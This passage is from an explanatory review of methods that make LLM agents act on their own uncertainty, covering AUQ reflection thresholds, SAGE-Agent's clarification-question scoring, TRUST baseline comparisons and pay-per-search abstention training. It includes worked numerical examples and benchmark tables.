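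If the confidence falls below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 0.95, the agent rereads its explanation and produces three revised actions in parallel instead of carrying out the original action. The score for each distinct action is the sum of the confidences of the revisions that chose it, divided by three. If two revisions choose to open the fridge, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and one chooses to go to the sink, with a confidence of 0.95, the scores are 0.53 and 0.32, and the agent opens the fridge.

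When the agent sees only its last five steps, a winning score below the threshold makes it load the full history and reflect again. If only two of three revisions agree, their score cannot exceed 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.85 any disagreement triggers this step, which takes more compute.

The table shows success rates on 140 tasks from each of two environments. Majority voting samples six actions at every step and takes the most common one.

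| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Majority voting | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Remembered doubts only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both (AUQ) | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Most of the gain comes from reflection. On ALFWorld, the paper's figures are consistent with reflection rescuing 20 tasks and losing 5. AUQ beats majority voting by seven or eight tasks in each environment, so that advantage is suggestive at best.

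Reflection can also create false confidence. It often raised the agent's confidence more in failed attempts than in successful ones, partly because confidence started higher in the successful ones. The agent's final confidence was better calibrated with remembered doubts alone (an expected calibration error of 0.11) than with the full method (0.17).

The threshold works only if the agent's confidence already separates good steps from bad. A developer can raise the threshold for an agent that is uniformly overconfident. But if training has left the agent as confident in wrong steps as in right ones, reflection will start more or less at random. Zhang and colleagues tested strong models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and warn that stated confidence becomes less informative in models below about 7 billion parameters.

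### Asking when the answer is worth more than the question

SAGE-Agent calculates uncertainty from the tools' descriptions rather than by asking the model how sure it is. Suri and colleagues have a language model list the tool calls that could fit the request, with unknown details marked as unknown. A known detail has a certainty of 1, an unknown one with n possible values has a certainty of 1/n, and an unknown open-ended one has a tiny fixed certainty. The certainty of a call is the product of its details' certainties.

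The value of a question is the expected certainty of the best call after the user replies, minus the certainty of the best call now. Each question carries a penalty of 0.5 for each time the agent has already asked about the same detail. The agent stops asking when the best question's value minus its penalty is less than a tenth of the agent's current certainty.

Suppose a user wants a train ticket to Boston for tomorrow morning, and there are four departures and two classes. The best tool call has a certainty of 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125.

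- Asking about the departure would raise this to 0.5, so the question is worth 0.375.
- Asking about the class would raise it to 0.25, so the question is worth 0.125.

Neither question has a cost yet, and both values exceed the stopping point of 0.0125. Of the two, the agent asks about the departure. The certainty is now 0.5, and asking about the class has become worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent asks that too. If the user's reply doesn't settle the class, asking again would still be worth 0.5 but would now cost 0.5. The net value of zero is below the stopping point of 0.05, so the agent books its best guess. (A single question covering both details would have been worth 0.875 at the start.)

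As the example shows, the cost term does not penalize any first question. The calculation also counts only whether the call matches the user's intent, not how much a mismatch would matter, so the agent will ask about a trivial preference as readily as about a destination. Adding a fixed penalty for each question and assigning a larger value to calls that are hard to reverse would fix both problems.

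Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, a test with simulated users. On its ambiguous requests, SAGE-Agent with GPT-4o got 59.7% of tool calls fully right and asked 1.4 questions per task. The best alternative got 55.7% right and asked 2.6 questions. But SAGE-Agent asked about one question per task even when the request already contained every necessary detail.

Other designs refine how an agent decides whether to ask the user a question. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent rate its doubt about the request separately from its confidence in the action, and requires a question when that doubt is high. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) gives the decision to a separate clarifier, which is instructed not to ask for anything a tool could retrieve. That rule would have prevented the needless question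 about zip codes in Zhou and colleagues' example.

### Both methods as baselines for TRUST

Zhou and colleagues, who developed TRUST, compared it with AUQ and SAGE-Agent by running both competing methods themselves on two small Qwen3 thinking models.

| Model and method | When2Call accuracy | Calls without tools | False direct answers | BFCL-V4, multi-turn | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
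| 4B, no method | 69.4% | 41.5% | 17.1% | 52.0% | 52.9 |
| 4B, AUQ | 56.4% | 45.7% | 23.0% | 23.5% | 55.5 |
| 4B, SAGE-Agent | 73.4% | 0% | 8.9% | 41.5% | 52.5 |
| 8B, no method | 45.2% | 14.7% | 32.8% | 37.8% | 59.7 |
| 8B, AUQ | 34.3% | 37.2% | 37.0% | 10.0% | unreliable |
| 8B, SAGE-Agent | 71.9% | 0% | 11.0% | 36.4% | 59.7 |

The paper lists the missing score as 64.1, but 14 of the 16 figures in that row are exactly 6.00 below those of the 235-billion-parameter model, which suggests a copying error.

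AUQ made both models worse at choosing an action. This fits the warning about small models, although the 8-billion-parameter model is slightly above the stated limit. AUQ was also designed to improve single steps in long tasks, not to choose among the four actions of When2Call.

SAGE-Agent raised the larger model's accuracy by 27 points. Its perfect record on questions without tools probably has little to do with uncertainty, since the method builds its candidate calls from the available tools and has no candidates when there are none. In multi-turn conversations, SAGE-Agent lowered the smaller model's success rate by more than ten points. TRUST outperformed both methods on When2Call only after training on that benchmark's data.

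### Charging for each search

A penalty for searching during training can also make an agent reveal its uncertainty, without any confidence term. Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, reward correct answers and penalize searching, so the agent learns to search only when its own knowledge falls short. If the developer then removes the search engine, a request to search can count as an abstention.

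Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a search costs k. The agent is right with probability p from memory and s after searching, so searching pays when

s − k > p

With s = 0.9 and k = 0.2, the agent should search whenever p is below 0.7. A search request then indicates that the agent is less than 70% sure, even though the agent never states its confidence and the reward has no confidence term. A developer can move the threshold by changing k and retraining the agent.

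The signal fails on questions that a search wouldn't help much with. If p is 0.05 and s is 0.15, the fixed penalty for searching exceeds the 0.10 gain in expected reward, so the agent should guess from memory. Because the agent didn't search, that guess would look like a confident answer. Reducing the reward for right answers by a percentage for each search, instead of subtracting a fixed amount, would avoid this problem here. With a 20% reduction, the expected reward is 0.12 for searching and 0.05 for guessing, so the agent should search.

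### What each approach needs

| Approach | Labels | Token probabilities | Extra work in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCPO | Right or wrong, for training | Not for the confidence signal | A few tokens for the confidence |
| Yaldiz and colleagues' algorithm | The right option from a fixed list, for training | Yes, in training and in use | None |
| CAPO | Right or wrong, for training | Yes, in training and in use | None |
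| AUQ | A few, to set the threshold | No | A confidence at every step, and several more responses when it is low |
| SAGE-Agent | None | No | More model calls, and the user's time |
| Search charges | Right or wrong, for training | Not for the confidence signal | None |

Only AUQ and SAGE-Agent can be used with a closed model that offers neither training nor token probabilities, and SAGE-Agent also needs tool descriptions that list the permitted values. For an open model with checkable tasks, the training methods add almost no overhead once the agent is in use. They can also be combined with the other methods. For example, a model whose confidence separates its good steps from its bad ones would give AUQ a better trigger, though none of these papers tests such a combination.
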